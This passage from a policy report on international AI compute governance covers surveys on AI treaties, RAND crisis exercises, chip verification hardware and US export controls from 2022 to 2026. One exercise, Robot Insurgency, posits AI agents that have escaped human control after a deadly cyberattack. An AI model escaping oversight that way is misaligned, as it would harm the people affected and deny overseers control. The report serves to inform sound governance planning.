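These effects imply that having 160 members instead of 20 made up for extra costs of roughly 0.75% of GDP, or some $80 a month for an American household. The number of members also mattered more than their share of world emissions. If people think about AI in the same way, signing up compute-poor states could make a regime more popular in rich countries even though it would bring in almost no extra chips. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* likewise finds that action by other countries makes voters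 more willing to accept costly climate policy.

### Surveys on international AI rules

Surveys about AI now reach well beyond the West. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose rules that put safety ahead of innovation. Their preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as strong.

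Respondents in China and the United States, the countries whose participation matters most for a cap, did not share that preference. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The survey covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and support for international rules was strongest for warfare. Its questions did not mention costs or penalties, so the results cannot show what people would give up for an agreement.

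Gallego, Kuo and Raviv come closer to testing a treaty in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*. In mid-2024 they surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China about hypothetical agreements that had between 40 and 160 members and varied in level of enforcement and lead drafter. People strongly preferred wide membership and supported some forms of enforcement. In all six countries they preferred the United Nations as the drafter over the United States, China, the European Union, or India and Brazil together.

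Neither experiment varied whether the United States or China would be a member. Respondents had to guess whether an agreement with 160 members included either country.

Low public trust is another obstacle to a regime run by the two leading powers. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. About half of those surveyed trusted the European Union to regulate AI, and fewer trusted the United States or China, according to The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*. Scher and colleagues would initially give those two countries sole control of the Executive Council they propose.

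American voters seem more willing to accept limits on AI than their government's policy suggests. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a poll of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. But the poll covered domestic regulation, and a treaty might also require the United States to give China something. American Compass, a think tank, found that most Americans are sceptical of sharing technology with China. A deal in which both countries accept limits may therefore be easier to defend in an American election than one that gives China chips or models.

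### Officials and experts in a crisis

RAND, an American research institute, runs two-hour exercises in which players respond to an imaginary AI emergency. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs across nine scenarios.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players advising the American president learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within a year. An American company then announced that it had achieved AGI itself and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. In the formal models, the same difference in concerns distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from a coordination game.

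A second scenario, Robot Insurgency, starts with a cyberattack of unknown origin that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it with 50 players: seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts. The players considered the attack an act of war if China was responsible, but wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks if AI agents had escaped human control. They saw the two responses as incompatible, so the choice between them depended on finding out who or what was to blame. A real incident could also help or wreck negotiations depending on its cause, which gives the United States and China a reason to agree in advance on how to trace one.

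The largest of these studies, in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), involved 119 people in ten exercises about an AI-designed virus. None of the three scenarios (the virus, Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency) was a treaty negotiation. In the last two, all the players were on the American side, so nobody offered China chips, inspections or a vote, and nobody could refuse on China's behalf. Some other tabletop games include a Chinese team, but its refusals are only guesses about what Beijing would do unless its players have worked for the Chinese government.

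### How far the results carry

Laboratory games are best for comparing rules, because similar people play under each one. The direction of an effect is more likely to hold for governments than its size. The players were equals, had a few euros at stake and could all see the payoffs. Governments have worse information but better tools, including inspectors, sanctions and years of dealing with one another. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that countries' climate pledges in 2009 fell short of their shared goal, as the students' pledges did. This only mildly supports applying the results to governments, since the climate talks inspired the experiment.

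Surveys can establish which of several packages voters prefer. They are less reliable on how much cost voters will accept, because a respondent who has to pick one of two agreements may dislike both. Bechtel and Scheve therefore also asked how people would vote on each agreement in a referendum. Even then, respondents answer before any opponent has campaigned against the treaty. Public opinion also probably constrains an elected government more than it constrains China's.

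People with more influence may also want different things. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, respondents with high incomes, degrees and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than other respondents did, but did not differ on international rules. Few of them would have been officials, so the gap between voters and treaty negotiators could be larger or smaller than this.

To find out whether a refusal is firm, researchers have to keep improving the offer. If players representing a host state refuse inspections in return for 10,000 chips but accept them for 50,000, they were bargaining. If they refuse every offer, and other players in the same role do too, the objection is probably about sovereignty or security, and more chips won't help. Surveys of voters can't test this because voters don't negotiate, and the RAND exercises included no offers. Serving officials would be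 the most informative players, but they have a reason to hide how little their government would accept.

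## Engineering evidence: proof of compliance and security of supply

A state may refuse every offer of chips because it suspects that its rivals will break the rules in secret, or that its supplier will switch off the chips it buys. Offering more chips would not remove these doubts, but engineering can ease them. However, a device that lets outsiders confirm how a chip is working may also let them control the chip.

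### What inspectors could use today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. Two of its terms are metering and attestation. Metering means counting a chip's operations on the chip itself. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about itself with a secret key built in at the factory, so a checker can tell the statement is genuine.

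| Method | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Ready | Need many staff and are not continuous |
| Cloud firms' billing records | Ready | Miss clusters that companies own themselves |
| Power monitoring | Ready for rough detection | Cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Chip registry | Needs engineering | Secure chip identifiers are still unproven |
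| Location checks by signal delay | Needs engineering | Do not show what a chip is doing |
| Attestation with existing commercial features | Needs engineering | Designed to protect cloud customers, not to resist a hostile owner |
| Metering on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Needs research | Methods not yet provably secure |
| Off-switches in the chip | Needs research | Untested against physical attack |
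| Training runs that start only with several governments' approval | Only proposed | No prototype |

A registry or a reporting duty could begin with the methods near the top, but a cap on training depends much more on those near the bottom. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip methods would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By about 2032 on Ansari's pessimistic assumption, or 2036 on the optimistic one, chip production might be too dispersed for these methods to be imposed.

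These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further ahead. Deployment may also take less than four years. If the world's stock of compute doubled every year, chips made in the previous two years would provide three-quarters of it. But the older chips would still be enough for many smaller training runs.

Even the methods that are ready have had little testing against people who want to defeat them. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on disguised workloads. A developer could also hide a large training run by splitting it into smaller jobs. Ansari describes an analysis in which the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP. Cloud firms would have to share records to notice the split.

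Inspectors can be fooled too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men shipped the real servers to China, then filled a site with dummy servers with serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

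Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If a site has secretly sold 10% of its chips, a random request for 22 chips has about a 90% chance of including a missing one (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). The number needed hardly depends on the size of the site, so the burden would be trivial for a giant data centre but noticeable for a university. An international regime would presumably use its own agency's offices instead.

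### How a location check works

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). The signal has to go out and back, so

greatest possible distance = 150 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

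If a server in Singapore gets a reply after four milliseconds from a chip that should be in Johor, just across the border, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. In practice it would take at least 26, because light travels through optical fibre at two-thirds of its full speed.

A fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one is only weak evidence that it is far away, because congestion or an indirect cable route can also delay a reply. The location is also approximate. For example, the area within 600 kilometres of Singapore excludes China but includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Indonesia, so the check can show that a chip has not reached China but not which building it is in.

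Smugglers could use fast private cables to make a chip seem closer than it is. This would fool a checker who assumed ordinary internet speeds, but not one who used the formula above, since no signal travels faster than light. A stolen key would be more serious, because it would let another machine near the server answer in the chip's place. Avellar and Grunewald add that an attacker could take over a landmark server, and that the check cannot work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They estimate the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, less than the price of one small public cluster.

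Location checks have advanced quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that they would take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald, writing after others had built a basic prototype for Nvidia's H100, estimated that about one year would be enough. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a location check that timed signals to Nvidia's servers.

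CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, for audits by the US Commerce Department. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, probably about 1% or less of the world's AI compute. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that American lawmakers want to make location checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which several of them hope to attach to the annual defence bill.

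This progress makes conditional chip access easier to run, because suppliers can see whether a buyer has transferred its chips to someone else. It helps much less with verifying a cap, which requires knowing what the chips are doing.

### Chips that enforce agreed rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that could check what AI chips are doing. The device would be a sealed enclosure containing one chip, or a small group of them, and a second "guarantee processor" that handles everything going in and out.

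1. The guarantee processor records the chip's work and combines its records with those from other chips.
2. It signs a summary, for example that a model took less than a stated number of FLOP to train. The summary does not reveal the model, the data or the exact total.
3. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret key, so the chip can no longer sign valid statements. The circuit could also destroy the chip.
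4. In an optional version, the guarantee processor blocks work that breaks a set of rules. Several governments would have to approve any change to the rules. A chip that missed a regular update, due perhaps every three months, would stop working.

Petrie and colleagues argue that the fourth feature would make it hard for even the most powerful states to abandon an agreement on their own, so smaller states could rely on their promises. Suppose the United States promised Malaysia that no American company would exceed a cap. At present, Malaysia would have to trust every future American president. With these chips, a president who wanted to break the promise would need other governments' approval or a supply of different chips.

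The United States could get different chips more easily than almost any other state. Petrie and colleagues concede that a state able to produce chips could gradually leave by making ordinary ones again. If its factories added as much compute each year as it already owned, ordinary chips would make up a fifth of its total compute after three months. Malaysia would therefore get a warning if someone were watching the factories, but no permanent guarantee. A warning is most useful to states that can respond to it, such as China or the other chip suppliers.

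In their simple model, such an agreement would last if a cheat had no more than a 75% chance of winning the race, an uncoordinated race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning were no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero and keeping the agreement counts as 1, cheating at these limits has an expected value of 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1. A government that thought winning was twice as good as keeping the balance would expect 1.35 from cheating, and the agreement would fail.

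Nobody has built such a device and tested it against physical attack. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure and the full design to take several years. Ansari adds that the effect on the chip's speed is still unknown.

The enclosure does not have to be unbreakable. A government with a specialised laboratory might defeat the protection on a few chips, but Ansari thinks attacking thousands one by one would be impractical, and wants attacks to leave evidence that inspectors can find. The number of chips an attacker would need depends on the limit on training compute. On the earlier assumptions, a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, whereas one of 10²⁴ FLOP (the cap that Scher and colleagues propose) needs about 150, which a laboratory might well manage. Ansari considers a flaw inserted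 during design or manufacture a more serious threat, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

### The fear of a remote off-switch

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that others could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and it demanded an explanation with supporting documents. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that American experts had revealed mature tracking and shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips. The quoted passage did not identify a specific flaw in the H20.

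Nvidia denied the allegation. Its longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued that a built-in switch would be a gift to hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found basic flaws. It also compared an off-switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

A day after Nvidia first rejected the claims, the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary asking the company for "convincing" proof (Jiang, 2025). A supplier that had installed a back door would presumably deny it too. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its public alarm may not reflect how worried its officials really are.

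Later events gave importers more reason for caution. In December 2025, Nvidia announced tracking software that it said customers could choose to install, and that could read data from chips but not change how they worked. Less than a year later, Nvidia was making the software compulsory for some foreign customers. A host state could reasonably conclude that an optional feature may later become compulsory, although the software still cannot switch chips off.

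The Chip Security Act would let the authorities locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). If Washington issued the licences, it could block chips that a foreign buyer had already paid for.

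A supplier can also do harm without an off-switch, by stopping deliveries. According to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*, Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. A buyer that loses future deliveries can keep using its old machines, but a remote shutdown could halt its hospitals and banks the same day. An off-switch would solve the regime's problem of states that join, collect their chips and leave, but it would also give cautious states a strong reason not to join.

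### Sharing control of the switch

One remedy is to divide the power to stop chips among several governments, but the effect depends on the voting rule. Suppose ten governments hold keys and seven must agree, so any four can block a decision. If chips run until the group votes to stop them, four governments can protect a member that cheats. If chips instead need regular votes to renew their licences, four governments can shut down everyone's chips. The compulsory updates that Petrie and colleagues describe carry this second risk. Ansari finds that proposals for shared control are still concepts without a detailed design.

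A regime could also limit which workloads a shutdown can stop. Petrie and colleagues include a category of irrevocably allowed workloads, which might protect a hospital's systems during a political dispute. A small state might value that protection more than having one vote in ten.

Open designs would let importers look for hidden functions. Nvidia has published the code of the Fleet Intelligence software that runs on customers' machines. But the chips sign their reports with certificates that depend on Nvidia's master key, and an Nvidia service checks whether the reports are valid. Other governments can read the code but still have to trust Nvidia for the result. Shared control would require a verification service that several governments could run themselves.

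Published designs also do not show what a factory actually made. Petrie and colleagues propose that experts from different countries take apart sample components and compare them with the design. This should be fairly good at detecting a flaw in a whole production run, since any sample would contain it, but poor at detecting a few altered chips sent to one customer. An importer worried about receiving altered chips could take samples from its own deliveries and have its own engineers examine them.

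The simplest protection is to use chips that report but cannot enforce. Petrie and colleagues point out that verification alone gives no state new power to coerce others. Reports can still expose secrets, but a host state that would never accept a foreign off-switch might accept signed summaries together with seals, cameras and visits. If no method can show what certain chips are doing, members could agree to power them down and check that they stay off, which is much easier.

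### Promises that hardware cannot secure

No chip can guarantee that a donor will keep paying for shared compute, or that a government will defend an ally. The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists several ways to make these commitments believable, including a record of keeping earlier promises. The next section covers the American record on chip exports.

Phased steps reduce what either side can lose at once. The essay suggests that China might halt some frontier AI work without dismantling the programme, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. If two states exchange benefits worth $10 billion in ten equal steps, a state that cheats gains at most $1 billion and forfeits the rest. This deterrent is weak at the last step, when a cheating state has nothing left to forfeit. The option to restart also loses value over time, because a halted programme loses staff and its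 chips age. If the other side keeps advancing, the option may be worth little after a year or two.

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds money or other assets and releases them only when the parties meet agreed conditions. Escrow suits aid to compute-poor states particularly well. Funding the 118 small public clusters priced earlier for two years would cost about $5.8 billion. If donors deposited that money in advance, a change of government in one rich country could not immediately shut the clusters down. Money or claims on chip-hours would make better deposits than chips, which become outdated in storage.

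Escrow is less useful for restraining a great power. To deter cheating, the deposit multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain. If cheating is worth $10 billion and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, the deposit must be more than $20 billion. A government that expected AI to bring military dominance would value that gain far above any plausible deposit. Choosing a custodian would also be difficult. Russia lost access to roughly $300 billion of central bank reserves in 2022 because the institutions holding them were in countries that imposed sanctions.

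Setting penalties in advance saves members from arguing about the response during a crisis, but someone must still be willing to impose them. In Gan's model, a leader that fears an open race may prefer to ignore cheating. Licensed chips could make one penalty automatic, because a state's licences would expire if it left. Like a harsh exit clause, this would bind states that import chips much more than states that make their own.

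All these devices work only if states that break promises continue to suffer for it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* questions whether they will. A state with a large enough lead in AI might gain new weapons, enormous wealth or even protection from nuclear attack, and could then break almost any agreement with little consequence. Other states might foresee this and refuse deals today that would otherwise suit them, even if their fear turned out to be wrong. Suppose a partner offers a state benefits worth one unit a year for ten years, but the state believes the partner will be beyond punishment after three. It will value the offer at about three units instead of ten.

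The argument is speculative, as the essay says of its own examples, but it implies that a doubtful state will value early benefits more than larger ones promised for later. It also implies that an agreement is more believable if it stops either side from gaining a decisive lead than if it lets the leader advance in return for future payments. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could install its model on secure chips in another country. The receiver could use the model privately but not copy it, and the developer could not withdraw it. The receiver would therefore keep something of value even if relations collapsed, although the model would gradually fall behind newer ones.

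### Rules that assume an independent regulator

Some treaty plans rely on a kind of regulator that China does not have. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, includes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI and depends on national regulators independent enough of politicians to stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and the government, and often enforce rules in campaigns that follow political priorities. For example, China created a separate electricity regulator in 2003 and merged it into the government's energy administration ten years later.

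Local officials are another weak point. During the clean-air campaign that began in 2013, officials in industrial provinces such as Hebei under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local factories, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. AI companies and data centres bring investment and prestige, so local governments could have similar reasons to shield them.

The United States does not fit the assumption very well either, since one president created its AI reporting rules and the next revoked them. But a treaty that made regulatory independence a condition of membership would require China to change its political system, and no plausible offer of chips would persuade it to do that. Certification would be more acceptable if it tested results, such as whether inspectors can enter a site at short notice.

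China's civil nuclear industry offers a partial model. Its regulators are part of the state, yet they work with IAEA inspectors and are well regarded for their technical competence. But China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and chose which civilian sites to offer for inspection, so the arrangement has never tested whether China would open a site it wanted to hide.

Inspectors from Beijing could help when a local government protects a favourite company, but they would not help if the central government decided to cheat. Other members would then need their own inspectors, or chips whose records Beijing could not alter. As more of China's chips come from Chinese factories, the United States would have to decide whether to trust keys made by Huawei, much as China now has to decide whether to trust Nvidia's.

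## Field evidence: American chip export rules, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022 the United States has decided which countries may buy its most advanced AI chips, and it has increasingly asked for something in return. This is the nearest thing to a real test of conditional chip access, with billions of dollars at stake rather than the few euros students play for in experiments. But Washington sets the conditions alone, mostly to keep computing power from China, and accepts no limits on its own AI. The record is therefore better evidence of what governments will give up for chips than of whether they would join a regime that bound everyone.

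| Date | Step | Main terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls | Licences for advanced chips and chip-making machines going to China | In force, with many changes |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Licences worldwide, with caps for most countries | The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Gulf deals | Chips for investment and security promises | Large approvals in November 2025; better terms for the UAE in July 2026 |
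| January 2026 | New policy on China | Case-by-case review for some older chips | China discouraged purchases |
| March 2026 | Draft rule | Conditions that rise with the size of the order | Officials withdrew it within days |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for five more countries | In force |

### Caps for most of the world

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, introduced the controls on 7 October 2022 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). It wanted to stop foreign armed forces and intelligence services from using AI to design weapons, speed up military decisions and watch citizens. In 2023 it extended the controls to more countries, and to companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such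 as China. Neither the original controls nor the extension set terms on which China could regain access, so neither tested an inducement.

The AI Diffusion Rule applied conditions to nearly the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced chips to any country and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. The rule divided countries into three tiers, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains in *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

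- Eighteen close allies, including Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, could buy without a limit.
- Countries under an arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect a refusal.
- Every other country, from India and Poland to Yemen, could import the equivalent of 49,901 H100s in total through 2027.

A middle-tier country could raise its cap to about 100,000 chips by signing an agreement with the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. A company could separately win approval for up to 320,000 chips by the end of 2027 if it met strict security requirements and showed that it was cutting its supply links with China. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

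Of all the American rules, this one came closest to Belfield's chip bargain. A government that signed would have been allowed to buy about another 50,000 H100s, which CSIS prices at roughly $1.25 billion. Companies from allied countries that wanted blanket approval to build elsewhere had to notify American authorities when they trained an advanced model, a condition that resembled a duty in a compute regime.

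The caps would have affected countries unevenly. Each capped country could have built 21 of the public clusters priced earlier, since each cluster's 1,000 B200 chips equal about 2,300 H100s by CSIS's conversion. The Abu Dhabi campus, at 20 million H100-equivalents, would have needed 400 times the UAE's cap. However, a separate allowance would have let American companies place up to 7% of their computing power in any one middle-tier country. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose most, because developers there planned to expand data centres from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027.

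CSIS also warned that governments would resent a rule meant to keep them a generation behind the frontier. They might work together to build separate AI technologies, or turn to open models, many of them Chinese, since the rule did not control published model weights.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody learned whether governments would have signed to get the higher cap. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) lists the official reasons: burdens on industry, damage to American innovation, and friction with partners that the rule had put in a second tier. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) reports that American AI companies had split over the rule. The reversal shows that a supplier state may abandon a conditional offer before any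 buyer has had to respond.

### What the UAE paid

The same month, the United States and the UAE agreed a framework for AI cooperation. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for two companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the UAE accepted American security terms, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. Tom's Hardware reports that the licences required one dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar the UAE spent on its own.

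Such terms would raise the cost of the hardware for other countries by less than the doubling that Tom's Hardware claims, because the investor owns the assets it buys in the United States. Suppose a $10 billion project in the Gulf requires $10 billion of investment in the United States, and this money earns two percentage points a year less than it would elsewhere. The condition then costs $200 million a year. If the investor would have put the money into American data centres anyway, the condition costs nothing. A rich oil exporter can meet such a condition much more easily than Malaysia or Kenya could.

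In July 2026 the US made its chip export rules much more favourable to the UAE. Under the rule set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned corporations, can import AI chips without a licence. So can eight American companies and the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). But to keep this status, G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to BIS, which is a striking demand to make of a host state that wants its own AI industry.

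It is hard to tell how much the UAE gave in exchange for chips. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) links the chip approvals to promised matching investment. But the Federal Register also cites the country's defence partnership with the United States, its controls on re-exports and its help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It puts existing Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, so some of the promised money would probably have come anyway. The removal of Huawei equipment is better evidence of a real concession, because it was a burden the UAE had little other reason to accept.

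The stated reasons and conditions concern defence, trade and diversion. They include no safety tests for models and no limit on training runs. Saudi Arabia received chips in the same round of approvals but not the July upgrade. What it agreed to in return is less well documented.

### An offer that China discouraged

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had normally refused licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it would consider applications individually from January 2026. The policy covered the H200 and weaker chips but not the newer B200, and the conditions were demanding.

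- Sales of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of its sales to American customers.
- The exports could not delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for American buyers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer had to check its own customers and block remote access by barred users.

The president added a 25% tariff on such chips passing through the United States to foreign customers. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes reports that Chinese customs had stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told companies not to buy them unless necessary.

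Among the governments in this record, China's most clearly turned towards other suppliers. As with its alarm over off-switches, it is hard to tell how much of this came from fear of a rival and how much from a wish to help Chinese chipmakers. The American offer was also poor, since it covered only older chips and Washington could change the terms at any time. Nvidia's later halt to its licensed sales probably did not reassure the officials who had advised against buying. China would probably respond similarly to a compute regime that offered it only permission to buy chips, which the seller could withdraw.

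### The draft that mentioned inspections

On 5 March 2026, Bloomberg reported a draft rule whose conditions depended on the size of an order. The Fudan University article and Tom's Hardware describe similar terms.

1. For up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a buyer would get quick approval.
2. For larger orders, a buyer would need advance permission and would have to disclose its business activities. American officials might also inspect the site.
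3. For 200,000 chips or more under one operator in one country, the host government would have to give security assurances, and the buyer would have to invest in American AI.

By CSIS's conversion, 200,000 GB300s equal about 760,000 H100s, or two and a half of the Oracle clusters described earlier. The third set of conditions would therefore have applied only to enormous sites. The second set would have applied to many ordinary sites, including some in allied countries that the Diffusion Rule had not capped.

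Fudan University's analysis argues that inspections would make a foreign data centre something like an American enclave, and that companies would have to choose between protecting their customers' secrets and keeping their chip supply. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help prevent diversion, but worried that Washington wanted leverage over allies more than it wanted security. A White House official said that the draft did not reflect the president's views. The government withdrew the draft on 13 March.

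This proposal came closer than any other American proposal in the period to exchanging chips for inspection, but it lasted only eight days after becoming public. Foreign governments never had to accept or refuse it, so the episode is better evidence about the supplier, whose industry and officials may block conditions before buyers do. Three days later, the Commerce Department invited companies to propose export packages of American chips, models and software. The invitation fit the friendlier approach behind Pax Silica, a supply-chain coalition that the next section covers.

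### Chips for rent

Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

BIS moved to close this route on 16 November 2026 with a rule that took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies, or others from embargoed countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited by The Vanguard USA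 (2026).

This threshold is very low. It equals about 330 B200s, which would draw about two-thirds of a megawatt on the figures used earlier. These chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in ninety days, roughly a fortieth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Diffusion Rule let companies buy more than twice this amount without a licence.

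The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how the control works. Chip sellers must find out whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners. If the data centre will not or cannot tell them, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, which will help Chinese shopping and social media companies.

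The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. When it reviews applications, BIS will consider how effective the destination country's export controls are and how well that country cooperates on enforcement. A company's access to chips will therefore depend partly on its government's conduct, as it would under Belfield's scheme, except that a single supplier state will judge that conduct. The Vanguard USA adds that countries that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their exports to the United States.

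The UAE kept its better terms. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries where exports to any buyer now need a licence, but BIS will presume approval for most Emirati applications. The limits on serving Chinese companies still apply in the UAE.

The rule may not last in its present form. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over such services. Congress has not enacted that bill, so WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS also claims its 2023 rule already covered chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company and chips whose main user was a Chinese company with remote access. Companies that read the 2023 rule more narrowly now have to consider reporting themselves for past sales. A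 host state might likewise worry that an American agency will later decide some of its current practices were already illegal.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with facilities in Malaysia, became the best-known suspected case of diversion. Moving chips from Malaysia to China without a licence would break American rules, but renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese companies was widely thought to be legal until November 2026. The evidence on whether Megaspeed moved chips to China is different from the evidence on whether it rented them to Chinese companies.

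| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment | Bloomberg's estimate from trade records |
| It rented much of its equipment to Alibaba | Press reports |
| It diverted chips to China | Under criminal investigation in the United States, with no charges; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| A former executive worked for Chinese intelligence | A suspicion of American officials, with no court finding; China calls it groundless |

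The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, according to a government timeline in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). American officials carried out an in-person check in 2025, and Nvidia had stopped selling to the company by June of that year. The department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. Selling to a listed company requires a licence, which officials usually refuse. By the time of the listing, reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and the former Megaspeed executive had turned the case into a scandal.

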